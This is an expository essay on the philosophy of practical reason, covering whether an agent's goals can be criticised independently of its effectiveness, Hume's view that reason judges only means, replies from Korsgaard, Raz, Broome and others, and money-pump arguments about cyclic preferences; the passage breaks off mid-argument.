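# Whether an agent's goals can be judged apart from how well it pursues them

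## Five questions about an agent and its goal

Practical reason is the capacity to decide, by reflection, what to do. Philosophers who study it ask how deliberation leads to action and what standards we can use to judge the result. According to *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024), one of the field's main disputes is whether those standards apply to an agent's goals or only to the means the agent takes. An agent here is anything that has goals and acts on them. Most of the literature is about individual people, but the term also covers animals, organisations and machines.

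Most people would say that a burglar who plans well is a better planner than a nurse who plans badly, but that the nurse has the better aim. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether these two judgements are independent. One view, usually traced to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, is that reason applies only to means, not to goals. Immanuel Kant, writing later in the same century, held that reason also requires people to follow a moral law, whatever they want. The disagreement is hard to follow at first, partly because people use words like "rational" and "successful" for several different verdicts.

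### Goals and reasons

Philosophers mostly write "end" where ordinary English has "goal". An agent wants a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps to bring about another goal. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* gives the example of someone who decides to quit smoking and therefore spends less time around smokers. Avoiding smokers is an instrumental goal, because she would no longer need to do it if she learned that their company made no difference to her quitting. Quitting is probably instrumental too, since people tend to quit for their health. The "only" matters because people can want something both for its own sake and for what it helps to bring about. For example, someone can have friendship as a final goal and also get pleasure from having that goal.

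Having a goal usually means more than wishing for something. In another of Way's examples, a person wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see the last showing of a film. She cannot do both. It is not irrational for her to want both, but it is irrational for her to *intend* both. For this reason, many recent philosophers treat goals as things that agents intend, while an older tradition treated them as things that agents desire.

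A stated goal is the goal that an agent or its maker says the agent has. It may differ from the goal the agent acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) describes a corrupt finance minister who taxes sugary drinks because the tax will benefit her husband's company, which sells low-sugar ones. If she tells the public that she wants to reduce childhood obesity, that is her stated goal, but the goal she is acting on is her husband's profit.

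In philosophy, a normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it moves the agent. The tax would reduce obesity, which is a normative reason for the minister to impose it even if she does not care about obesity at all. Her husband's profit is her *motivating* reason, the one she acts on, but it does not help justify the tax. Normative reasons can conflict. If a joke is funny but will embarrass someone, there is a reason to tell it and a reason not to, so a person can have a reason to do something that on balance she ought not to do.

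### The physician and the poisoner

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), compared the instructions a physician follows to cure a patient with those a poisoner follows to kill a victim. He called both imperatives of skill, which are rules for getting a result that someone might want. He wrote that the two sets of instructions are "to this extent of equal worth", since each serves its purpose perfectly. Whether the purpose is rational and good "is not the question here". He added that parents cannot know which goals their children will one day have, so they teach them skill in the means to all sorts of goals, and commonly neglect to correct their judgement of which goals are worth having.

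The words "to this extent" carry some weight. Kant also believed in a command of reason that does not depend on anyone's goals, and the poisoner violates it. So the physician and the poisoner are equals in one respect and unequals in another, and there are in fact at least five things to ask about either of them:

1. Did the agent succeed?
2. Is the agent effective?
3. Do the agent's attitudes cohere with one another?
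4. Does the agent have reason to pursue this goal?
5. Is the goal morally legitimate?

Three more characters help to distinguish the answers. A lucky poisoner buys a powder from a stranger who swears that it is deadly. The powder is harmless to nearly everyone, but the victim has a rare allergy and dies. A mistaken physician, who cures most of her patients, gives the right dose from a bottle labelled as the right drug. The supplier has always been reliable, but this time someone at the factory filled the bottle with the wrong substance, and the patient dies. A dithering poisoner, who puts off most things, intends to kill his uncle and believes that he must decide tonight to buy the arsenic. He neither decides to buy it nor gives up the plan.

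| Agent | Succeeded? | Effective? | Coherent? | Reason to pursue the goal? | Goal morally legitimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled physician | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skilled poisoner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Lucky poisoner | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Mistaken physician | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dithering poisoner | No | No | No | Disputed | No |

### Success and effectiveness

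An agent succeeds when it achieves its goal, whether by skill or by luck. Effectiveness is a tendency to achieve one's goals across a range of circumstances. The lucky poisoner succeeded, but the drink would have left almost any other victim unharmed. The mistaken physician failed, although she would have cured her patient with almost any other bottle.

A single result is therefore weak evidence of effectiveness, and people rely on it too much. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) described to their subjects decisions that other people had made under uncertainty, and how each had turned out. Some were medical decisions by a physician or a patient, and others were gambles for money. The subjects rated the quality of the thinking, the competence of the decision maker, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. They understood that they had all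 the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome gave them no further basis for judging the thinking. They still rated the same decision more favorably when it had turned out well.

The first of these experiments had only 20 participants. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online. They compared ratings from separate groups of people, whereas the original experiment compared each person's own ratings. The bias appeared again in the same direction, and FORRT lists the replication as successful in its replication atlas, under *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

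### Coherence

Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's beliefs, intentions and preferences. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of a person who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that to do so she must get on her bike now, but does not intend to get on it now. Each of these attitudes may be fine by itself, but they are incoherent together.

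Her failure is one of instrumental rationality, which is choosing means that suit one's goals, given what one believes. Instrumental rationality is part of structural rationality, which also rules out other kinds of incoherence, such as holding two beliefs that plainly contradict each other, intending two things that one believes to be incompatible, or refusing to intend what one believes one ought to do.

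A critic can find this sort of fault without deciding whether the goal is good. Kiesewetter and Worsnip point out that people who disagree about whether a goal is worth pursuing should still be able to agree that it is incoherent to intend it while not intending the means one believes necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) makes the same point about Kant's own pair. A doctor who does not intend the means he believes necessary to cure his patient is incoherent in the same way as a poisoner who does not intend the means he believes necessary to kill. The critic also doesn't need to know much about the agent's circumstances, since a description of what the dithering poisoner intends and believes is enough to show that he is incoherent.

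Many philosophers avoid concluding that the dithering poisoner ought to buy the arsenic by treating the requirement as a ban on intending an end and believing a means necessary without taking that means. Way calls this the wide-scope principle. One can comply with it by taking the means or by dropping the end, so the poisoner can become coherent by giving up the murder. Critics ask, among other things, what reason anyone has to comply with the principle, but most participants in the debate want to avoid saying that a man can give himself a reason to buy arsenic merely by deciding to kill his uncle.

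An agent can be coherent even when its beliefs are false. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic, mistakes petrol for gin, mixes it with tonic and drinks it. The man fails to get what he wanted, but his intention fits his desire and his belief exactly, and Williams concluded that he acts rationally relative to his false belief. Williams also thought it very odd to say that the man *has* a reason to drink the petrol, although the man thinks he has one.

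The opposite case comes from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that his only escape is through the open window. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames consume him. All his relevant beliefs are true, but he is badly irrational. If a gust had blown him into a firemen's net, he would have achieved his goal of staying alive but been just as irrational.

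### Reason to have the goal

Someone may be perfectly coherent and still be doing something foolish. Kiesewetter and Worsnip mention a person who intends to gamble her life savings on a horse race. Her attitudes may be consistent, since she may want the thrill and accept the odds. People who call her irrational mean that there are strong reasons against what she intends. They are judging her substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to the reasons one has, including reasons for and against having a goal.

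The phrase "the reasons one has" deals with cases of innocent ignorance. In an example that Kiesewetter and Worsnip take from Broome, Lois has no way of knowing that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but it would be odd to call her irrational for eating it. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it requires people to respond only to reasons that their evidence makes available. By that standard, the mistaken physician did nothing irrational when she gave the drug. The lucky poisoner did badly even at forming beliefs, since a stranger's word was poor evidence that the powder would kill. He overrated that evidence, but his attitudes still cohered, because a person can overrate evidence without any conflict among his attitudes.

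The reasons for having a *goal* are more contentious, hence "disputed" in the table. On a desire-based theory, roughly, a person has reason to do whatever would best satisfy his strongest present desires for things for their own sake. On a value-based theory, his reasons depend on what is worth achieving, whatever he desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and who knows which button to press. His intention to press it is coherent on anyone's account, but he ought to form it on a desire-based theory and presumably ought not to on a value-based one. The same is true of the skilled poisoner, provided that killing is what he most wants. For the physician, the answer is "yes" on both theories, because she wants to cure her patient and curing him is worth doing.

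Some philosophers, including Broome and T. M. Scanlon, would use the word "rational" only for coherence. They would say that the gambler ought not to bet, but not that she is irrational. Others think incoherence is a fault only because it shows that at least one of a person's attitudes lacks good reasons. On either view, we still need to ask both whether a person's attitudes fit together and whether her goal is worth pursuing.

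### Moral legitimacy

A goal is morally legitimate if morality permits the agent to pursue it. The gambler with no dependants may be wronging nobody, so her goal may be legitimate even though she has strong reasons against it. It is harder to say whether someone can have no reason to give up a goal that morality forbids. Kant thought this was impossible, since he took the moral law to be a law of reason. Foot disagreed in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), where she compared morality with etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who do not care about it, but whether they have any reason to obey it is a separate question. She wrote that someone who rejects morality because he sees no reason to follow its rules is guilty "of villainy but not of inconsistency". She thought he need not be irrational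 either, since irrational actions are those in which a man in some way defeats his own purposes. A reader who sides with Foot can condemn the skilled poisoner outright and leave open whether he has any reason to stop.

### Three claims about independence

The question of whether an agent's goals can be judged apart from how well it pursues them covers three claims, and each could be true while another is false.

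The independence claim is that every combination of final goal and degree of effectiveness is possible in an agent. If it is true, there could be a poisoner as capable as the best physician, and a supremely capable agent whose final goal was to count blades of grass.

The no-standard claim is that there is no rational standard by which a final goal can be faulted. It covers only final goals, since all sides agree that an instrumental goal is a poor one if it does not lead where the agent thinks it does. It does not rule out moral criticism, so someone can accept it and still call the poisoner wicked. A Kantian can accept the independence claim and reject the no-standard claim, holding that brilliant poisoners are possible and that their goals are contrary to reason. It is also possible to reject the independence claim and accept the no-standard claim. Suppose that, as a matter of psychology,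 every agent above a certain level of ability lost interest in cruelty. The independence claim would then be false, but it would not follow that cruel goals violate any rational standard.

The separate-evidence claim is that one can find out what an agent's goal is without assuming how competent it is, and find out how competent it is without assuming its goal. Suppose an onlooker sees a man stir a harmless powder into a guest's wine, and the guest drinks it and feels well. The man may be an inept poisoner or a competent host spicing the wine. If the onlooker knew he was competent, she could infer that he meant no harm, and if she knew he meant harm, she could infer that he was incompetent. She can't infer his goal or his competence from what she saw alone. The claim is about what observers can know, so it could fail even if every combination of skill and goal were possible and no goal were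 contrary to reason.

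## The view that reason judges only means

The usual source for the no-standard claim is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a short chapter of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Most moral philosophers before Hume had described virtue as a victory of reason over passion. Hume set out to show that reason and passion cannot conflict. He used "passions" to mean desires and aversions as well as emotions like anger and fear.

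### Hume's argument

Hume held that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions", because it can neither move us to act by itself nor hold a passion back. Reasoning, in his view, either works out abstract relations among ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects from experience. Both kinds only direct an impulse that comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and knowing that one thing causes another makes no difference to what we do if we are indifferent to both. Only a contrary impulse could hold a passion back, and if reason could supply one, it could also move us to act by itself, which Hume had already denied.

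This is an argument about psychological power, and a passion that reason cannot stop might still be unreasonable. Hume therefore added an argument about what "unreasonable" can mean:

1. Something can be contrary to reason only if it can disagree with the truth.
2. Only something that represents the world, as a belief does, can disagree with the truth.
3. A passion represents nothing.
4. So a passion cannot itself be contrary to reason.

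In support of the third step, Hume wrote that when he is angry he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. He allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person acts on it by means that will not achieve the end. Both cases involve a false judgement, and he insisted that, properly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and the passion is not. The passion tends to disappear once the person recognises the mistake. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste delicious stops longing for it when he learns that it doesn't.

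Hume held that a preference can be contrary to reason only if it rests on a false belief. He wrote that it is not against reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He said the same of choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness, and of preferring what one admits is the lesser of two goods. He thought people feel restrained by reason because passions such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children often work so calmly that people mistake them for reasoning.

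The third step can be corrected without giving up the argument. Anger is usually anger *at* someone and a desire is a desire *for* something, but a desire for peace is not a claim that there is peace, so the outbreak of war does not make it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Hume in roughly this way, as holding that passions are not attempts to represent the world correctly. The first step is harder to defend because it assumes that reason only discovers truth and falsehood, which Kant's followers deny.

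### From Hume to the desire-based theory

Even if every step is sound, the argument shows that reason judges only beliefs, not that it judges only means. Intentions and actions, like passions, don't represent the world, so on this argument reason can't judge them either. Suppose a driver heading for Memphis stays on a highway that does not go there. On Hume's account, his belief about the road is at fault, but his intention to stay on it is not. Broome's man singing in the burning hotel has no false beliefs, so Hume would have to say that nothing about him is irrational.

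Many philosophers have concluded that Hume recognised no norms of practical reason. Hubin (1999) defended a Humean view in *What's Special About Humeanism*, but remarked that Hume himself seems to have had no theory of practical rationality. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay thinks it clearly follows from Hume's general position that neglecting the means to one's ends is not contrary to reason, though he knows of no passage where Hume says so outright. If this reading is right, which not everyone accepts, Hume put goals beyond rational criticism only by putting the choice of means beyond it too.

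Most later Humeans want a less drastic view, on which the dithering poisoner is irrational for not buying the arsenic but his wish to kill is not itself irrational. They usually get this result from the desire-based theory of reasons, which Hubin divides into two theses. The first, which he calls pure instrumentalism, is that anyone who has a reason for an end also has a reason for the means. The second is that an agent's reasons come ultimately from her own desires, in a broad sense that includes caring about things and valuing them. Someone can hold either thesis without the other.

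Tying reasons to desires is attractive because reasons ought to be the sort of thing that typically moves people, and desires do. Korsgaard objected that this gives Humeans no special advantage. They admit that people sometimes fail to do what they have most reason to do, so they can say only that reasons move us *in so far as we are rational*, and any theory can say that about whatever it counts as a reason. Hubin answers that every party should accept pure instrumentalism, properly understood, and that once they do, the Humean can claim a connection between reasons and actual motivation that no rival can. He does not offer this as a full defence of Humeanism.

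The desire-based theory has a subjective and an objective version. On the subjective version, a person's reasons depend on what would best satisfy her desires given what she believes, so the man in Williams's example who mistakes petrol for gin has a reason to drink it. On the objective version, reasons depend on the person's actual circumstances, so he has no reason to drink it. Both versions consider the agent's desires as a whole, which leaves some room to criticise what people aim at. If a man's strongest desire is for health and he lights a cigarette out of habit, he ought not to intend to light it. A person who chooses her own ruin against her strongest desires can also be criticised on this theory, although Hume would not have called her choice unreasonable. The only aims exempt from criticism are those an agent most wants for their own sake, taking all her desires together.

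That exemption covers the madman who most wants a nuclear war, since he is not mistaken about the button and has no stronger desire not to press it. A value-based theorist thinks the madman ought not to press it, but can also accept pure instrumentalism. The two sides disagree about whether there is any reason for the war, and so about whether there is any reason that could carry over to pressing the button.

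Many people will think the madman refutes the desire-based theory. A Humean can reply that, whether or not *he* has a reason to stop, he is dangerous and wicked and others have every reason to stop him. Foot and Williams both separated moral condemnation from the agent's own reasons in roughly this way.

### Is all practical reason instrumental?

Philosophers often summarize the Humean view with the slogan that all practical reason is instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several meanings of the slogan, some of which are much easier to defend than others.

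The view that reason judges only means can be read in two ways. It may mean that people are incoherent in practical matters only when they neglect the means to their ends. That is hard to believe, since structural rationality also rules out, for example, intending to do two things one believes to be incompatible. Or it may mean that the only truth about reasons is that they pass from ends to means. In that case nobody has any practical reasons, because an end can't pass on a reason unless there is a reason for the end itself. Hume's followers don't accept that conclusion, though Hume himself may have.

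A more defensible reading is that the only reason to do something is that it would help bring about a desired or valuable state of affairs. Critics reply that some actions honour or respect a value without promoting anything. Sylvan's example, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, is knocking on a friend's door and waiting for an answer. In that situation, respecting her privacy consists in knocking, and the person who knocks need not think of it as a way to bring something about. But even if every reason did depend on what an action would bring about, goals could still be criticised, because the valuable state of affairs might be one that the agent has no wish to bring about.

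The slogan supports the no-standard claim only if it means that all deliberation is about means, so that a person thinking about her final goals can find out only what she in fact wants. This view is consistent, but a value-based theorist will reject it because she thinks that whether something is worth wanting is a further question, and often a hard one. A Humean who offered the view as evidence for the desire-based theory would be assuming what he set out to show.

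### Korsgaard's objection

Humeans who accept a norm of taking the means to one's ends also have to explain what gives that norm its authority. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks they can't. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argued that nobody could violate the norm if Hume were right about what ends are, and that the norm has no force unless ends have some authority of their own.

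The argument about violation starts from the thought that a norm must be something people can fail to follow. Hume, on Korsgaard's reading, identifies a person's end with what he wants most, and treats what he actually does as the test of what he wants most. Suppose the dithering poisoner stays at home all evening instead of buying the arsenic. By this test he wanted most to stay at home, so staying at home was his end, and he took very effective means to it. The same would hold whatever he did. (Anyone who tries to infer goals from behaviour by a formal method faces a similar difficulty.)

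Korsgaard's example of a real failure is Howard, a man in his thirties who must have a course of injections now if he is to live past fifty. He refuses because he has a horror of injections. He agrees that a long and happy life is a greater good than avoiding them, he doesn't secretly want to die young, and he has not miscalculated. He seems plainly irrational, but he can't be judged irrational on a theory that a person's end is whatever he pursues.

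A Humean might respond by separating a person's ends from his conduct. Korsgaard's other argument applies to this reply. She asks why someone would be at fault for neglecting the means to an end if the only thing in its favor is that he happens to have it. Her own answer is that willing an end, unlike merely wanting it, involves committing oneself to it, or as she puts it, giving oneself a law. A person who does this must regard the end as in some sense good and as something there is reason to pursue, and he is required to take the means because of that commitment. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes in its abstract that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone". Unless there are also principles directing us to adopt certain ends, there can be no requirement to take the means to the ends we have.

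That conclusion is stronger than the argument about commitment seems to support. Even if everyone who wills an end regards it as good, it does not obviously follow that there are ends that reason requires everyone to have. The premise is also doubtful, because people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good. A man who despises his own craving for revenge can still pursue revenge well or badly. Korsgaard also argued that someone who was *always* diverted from his ends by timidity, idleness or depression would have no will distinct from his impulses, and so would not be an agent. Critics have replied that this gives him a reason not to fail constantly, but no reason to take the means to his end on any one occasion.

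Korsgaard's allies raise a further challenge, which Finlay sets out before answering. The norm is supposed to bind people whatever they desire, so its authority cannot come from any particular desire. A Humean who accepts it has therefore accepted one command of pure reason, and needs a principled reason for rejecting others, such as Kant's moral law.

### Three Humean replies

Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, responds to the objection that Humean views make irrational action impossible. He argues that people do whatever they expect to satisfy their desires most, and that it is rational for them to do so. If desire is measured the same way in both claims, everyone always acts rationally, so Sinhababu measures it differently in each. A person's actions depend on the force of her desires at the moment of choice, which vivid sights and imaginings can increase,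 while what is rational for her depends on the standing strength of her desires. We ascribe standing strengths even to people who are asleep. We can say that a sleeping man wants to quit smoking more than he wants to smoke, although a smoky room might make him light up once he is awake.

In symbols, let Δpᵢ(a) be the amount by which the agent believes that act *a* would raise the probability of satisfying her *i*th desire. Let fᵢ be the force of that desire at the moment and sᵢ its standing strength. Then:

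- she does the act for which Σ fᵢΔpᵢ(a) is greatest;
- the rational act is the one for which Σ sᵢΔpᵢ(a) is greatest.

A person may not do what he ought to do given the standing strengths of his desires. Suppose that Howard's desire to live past fifty has a standing strength of 10 and his aversion to injections a standing strength of 3. He believes that the injections would raise his chance of living past fifty from 0 to 0.9. Having them scores 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 and refusing scores 0, so he ought to have them. In the clinic, with the needle in front of him, the force of his aversion rises to 12. Having the injections now scores 9 − 12 = −3, and he refuses.

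This shows that a Humean can find Howard irrational by the standard of his own desires, but it does less to answer Korsgaard's question about authority. Sinhababu says that our intuitions about rationality concern standing desires. That is a fair account of how we judge Howard, but it doesn't explain why a standing desire should have authority over the one that is stronger in the clinic. And if Howard's horror of needles were strong enough as a standing desire, he would, on this view, be rational to refuse and die young.

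The American philosopher James Dreier argues that the norm of taking the means to one's ends has a special status that a Humean can accept. His argument, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrows a story by Lewis Carroll. A Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but asks why he must accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise, that if the premises are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too and repeats his question, as he could forever. More premises cannot help someone who won't draw inferences. Similarly, if a person won't take the means to her ends, giving her the further end of being instrumentally rational is useless, because she won't take the means to that end either. Dreier concludes that nobody can be receptive to reasons without accepting the norm, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. The second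 conclusion does not follow from the first. Even if having reasons at all requires a disposition to take means, that leaves open what one's reasons are, and they might include a reason to give up a final goal.

Finlay gives up the norm instead. He thinks a genuine command of reason must be one that people could violate and could reasonably be expected to follow, and he argues that no formulation of the norm meets both conditions. He knows that many philosophers find this denial unthinkable. His reply is the most consistent of the three because it leaves Korsgaard's allies no accepted command of reason to build on. But someone who adopts it cannot also say that reason judges only means, since in Finlay's view there is no command of reason about means either.

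### Does a murderer have reason to load the gun?

Suppose that a man intends to shoot his neighbour and his gun is empty. Does his intention give him a reason to load it?

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law and practical reason, wrote in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005) that a would-be murderer cannot create a reason to poison someone just by making the killing his goal. He thought the goal gives the murderer no reason at all, not even a weak one that other reasons outweigh.

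Raz did think that a person can have a reason to take the means to an end, but only when there is a reason for the end. Under what he called the facilitative principle, a person with an undefeated reason to do something also has a reason to follow any one of the available plans that would make it possible. This applies whatever the person's goals are. Raz imagined a woman, Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old child to feed. Feeding the child is not one of her goals, but she has a reason to do it and therefore a reason to buy food. The gunman has no reason to take the means to his goal, because he has no reason to pursue the goal itself.

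A desire-based theorist will say that whether the gunman has a reason to load the gun depends on what he wants. If killing his neighbour would best satisfy his strongest desires, he has a reason to do it, and so a reason to load the gun. If he wants even more to stay out of prison, and he would certainly be caught, he ought not to load it, even though he intends to kill. His intention alone does not give him a reason to load the gun on either theory.

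Cases in which the end is good but the means is terrible are harder. Suppose that someone has reason to improve a college's policy, that any change needs a unanimous vote, and that one old don will block every change for as long as he lives. Does the reformer have *some* reason to kill the don? Hubin considers a similar case, in which the Devil offers a thirsty hiker a cold ale in exchange for the soul of the hiker's child. He suggests that the hiker does have a reason to accept, but that other reasons "swamp" it so completely that mentioning it would be misleading. Alternatively, he suggests, a theorist can describe the outcome in full, as getting a drink by giving up the child's soul, and deny that there is any reason to bring *that* about. On a value-based theory, the gunman's case needs neither response, because there was no reason for the neighbour's death.

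### Narrow and wide requirements

Still, something is wrong with a man who intends to shoot his neighbour, believes that he must load the gun to do it, and does not intend to load it. The wide-scope and narrow-scope principles are rival ways of stating the requirement he violates. Let I(E) mean that someone intends an end, and I(M) that he intends a means. Let B mean that he believes he will achieve the end only if he intends the means, and let R(…) mean "rationality requires that …".

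- Narrow scope: if I(E) and B, then R(I(M)).
- Wide scope: R(if I(E) and B, then I(M)).

The belief has to be about *intending* the means because a dentist may know that pulling a patient's tooth will hurt him, and can still rationally pull it without intending the pain.

On the narrow-scope version, the gunman's intention and belief are enough for rationality to require him to intend to load the gun. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then he ought to intend to load it, which is very hard to accept. Finlay gives a milder example. A man whose end is to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary discovers that he can get one only by stealing it. A narrow-scope norm requires him to steal the ring, whereas a wide-scope norm lets him give up that end, just as it lets the dithering poisoner give up the murder.

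The gunman can satisfy the wide-scope requirement by intending to load the gun, giving up his plan to kill, or ceasing to believe that he needs to load the gun. According to the symmetry objection, as explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping*, these are not equally rational. A gunman who talked himself into believing that empty guns fire would satisfy the requirement, but he would surely be less rational than one who loaded the gun or gave up his plan. Giving up the plan also seems more like escaping the requirement than complying with it. A defender can reply that the self-deception violates other requirements, about evidence. That seems right about the belief, but it doesn't explain the apparent difference between carrying out the plan and giving it up.

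The wide-scope requirement also faces a problem with people who cannot change their minds. Suppose a ruler cannot give up either his intention to stay in power or his belief that he will stay in power only if he intends to kill his rival. He can then satisfy the requirement only by intending the killing. If he ought to satisfy it, and ought to take any necessary means to what he ought to do, then he ought to intend to kill his rival. Michael Bratman answers that our reason to be coherent comes from our reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who cannot revise his ends is not governing himself in that matter. But John Brunero points out that the ruler might not know his intention is fixed. He might deliberate carefully and then decide on the killing, which looks like self-government.

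Raz thought that the wide-scope strategy failed even for people who can change their minds. He argued that if someone has a reason to do one thing or another, doing either conforms to that reason, so there is a reason to do each. On this view, if the gunman has a reason to give up the murder or load the gun, he has a reason to load the gun. Broome objected that a hungry person has a reason to relieve her hunger, and killing herself would relieve it as surely as eating a sandwich, but it is hard to believe that hunger gives her any reason for suicide. If Broome is right, a reason to satisfy the wide-scope requirement need not be a reason to load the gun.

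### Bungling as a defect in the agent

The ruler's case and the dispute between Raz and Broome both depend on the assumption that people ought to be coherent, or at least have a reason to be. Raz rejected that assumption. He imagined a woman who has resolved to buy a certain car, knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, and says she never intends to make one. In Raz's view, whatever the merits of the car, the fault is in how she forms her intentions. It belongs with dithering, changing one's mind every other day, and pig-headed refusal to reconsider. He called it "an executive defect in the agent", something that limits her ability to be effective. If the outcome is better than it would have been had she functioned properly, she was lucky and deserves no credit.

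Skill at pursuing goals can be compared to eyesight. Good eyesight is valuable because of what people can do with it, and poor eyesight is a defect in anyone. But it does not follow that a sniper who is about to murder someone has a reason to see clearly.

One objection is that a verdict on how well a person is functioning does not seem to explain why she feels some pressure to change her mind when she notices her own incoherence. Raz's account provides the start of an answer. He held that people who have an end normally believe it is worth having, and so believe they have reasons to take the means. The woman with the car feels pressure because she thinks there are good reasons to buy it, though she may be wrong. This explanation works less well for someone who pursues an end he thinks worthless.

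According to Sylvan, philosophers have come to see Raz's doubts as special cases of a broader doubt about whether anyone has reason to be coherent in belief and action. Sylvan goes further and rejects instrumental rationality altogether, holding that coherent practical thought depends on what we do things *for the sake of*, which need not be a result we are trying to produce.

If Raz is right about bungling, a critic can fault the gunman for leaving his gun empty and also hold that he had no reason to load it. The first criticism is about how he functions as an agent, and the second is about what was worth doing. A Humean can make the first criticism, and so can a Kantian who believes the murder itself was contrary to reason. So even though we can judge how well someone pursues a goal without judging the goal, this is no evidence that the goal is beyond rational criticism.

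## Criticising goals by how they fit together

A critic with no view about which goals are good can still find fault with a person's goals. Two of them may conflict, or one may have begun as a means to another that it now gets in the way of. The person might drop a goal if he knew more, or might have acquired it in a way that reflects badly on him. A Humean can apparently make all these criticisms, so they help show how much the no-standard claim excludes.

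### Preferences that go in a circle

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. Both hold that no preference is irrational by itself. An extreme Humean adds no further restriction, while a moderate Humean adds that nobody can rationally hold certain sets of preferences together. To prefer one thing to another is, roughly, to be disposed to choose it over the other.

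Moderate Humeans usually insist that a person's preferences be transitive, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The most obvious violation is a cycle, in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

It is easy to fall into cyclic preferences. Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, imagines a philosopher with a free Saturday. He would rather work on his article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, because the article is important and he can write it in his pyjamas. He would rather volunteer than re-watch a television series, because choosing something so trivial seems callous. But he would rather watch television than write, because he is tired and nobody is morally required to write an article. He can hold all three preferences as long as he compares the options two at a time, but he would feel pressure to give one up if he considered all three preferences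 together. Worsnip defines attitudes as incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone fully aware of having them would be disposed to drop at least one.

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational, and not just uncomfortable, is the money pump. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) traces it to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes. Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences owns A, has 100 units of money, and will always pay 1 unit to exchange something for something she prefers.

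| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and 1 unit | C | 99 |
| 2 | C and 1 unit | B | 98 |
| 3 | B and 1 unit | A | 97 |

She made each trade willingly, and she ends up with what she started with, minus 3 units. After 33 such rounds, she has A and 1 unit left. The trader knew nothing that she didn't, so the fault seems to lie in her preferences.

One reply is that she could foresee the later trades and refuse the first. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson responds by constructing series of offers that exploit even agents who look ahead. The argument could also be challenged because it depends on the assumptions that she would pay some sum for every improvement and that she always trades up when she can. An agent who follows Herbert Simon's rule of satisficing, taking the first option that is good enough, could keep A and never enter the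 cycle. Filipović also cites a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig of more than 100 studies, which found no evidence that people with inconsistent preferences lose money in this way. That weakens the money pump as a practical warning, but it is weak evidence about rationality, since people may escape only because nobody has tried to exploit them.

The argument is also limited because it measures the agent's loss by her own wish for money. It shows that her preferences serve her badly given that wish, but not which of the three she should change.

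### Broome's argument against the moderate Humean

The most important objection for Humeans concerns what A, B and C are. Broome's example is Maurice, who can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. Between home and Rome, he prefers home, because sightseeing bores him. Between Rome and the mountains, he prefers Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But between home and the mountains, he prefers the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, yet he seems quite sensible.

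The natural defence of Maurice is that there are really four outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one thing, and staying at home after turning down the mountains, which is cowardly, is another. Let X ≻ Y mean that he prefers X to Y:

- With three outcomes: home ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home.
- With four outcomes: home (Rome refused) ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home (mountains refused).

The second list is not a cycle, but anyone can use the same defence. Filipović describes an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, or Volkswagen when Renault is on offer. He looks irrational, but he too can remove the cycle by counting "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes.

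Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs Broome's argument from cases like these. In outline:

1. A moderate Humean holds that no preference is irrational by itself, but that intransitive preferences are irrational together.
2. Any cycle disappears if an outcome counts as two outcomes whenever the agent chooses it over one alternative and rejects it for another.
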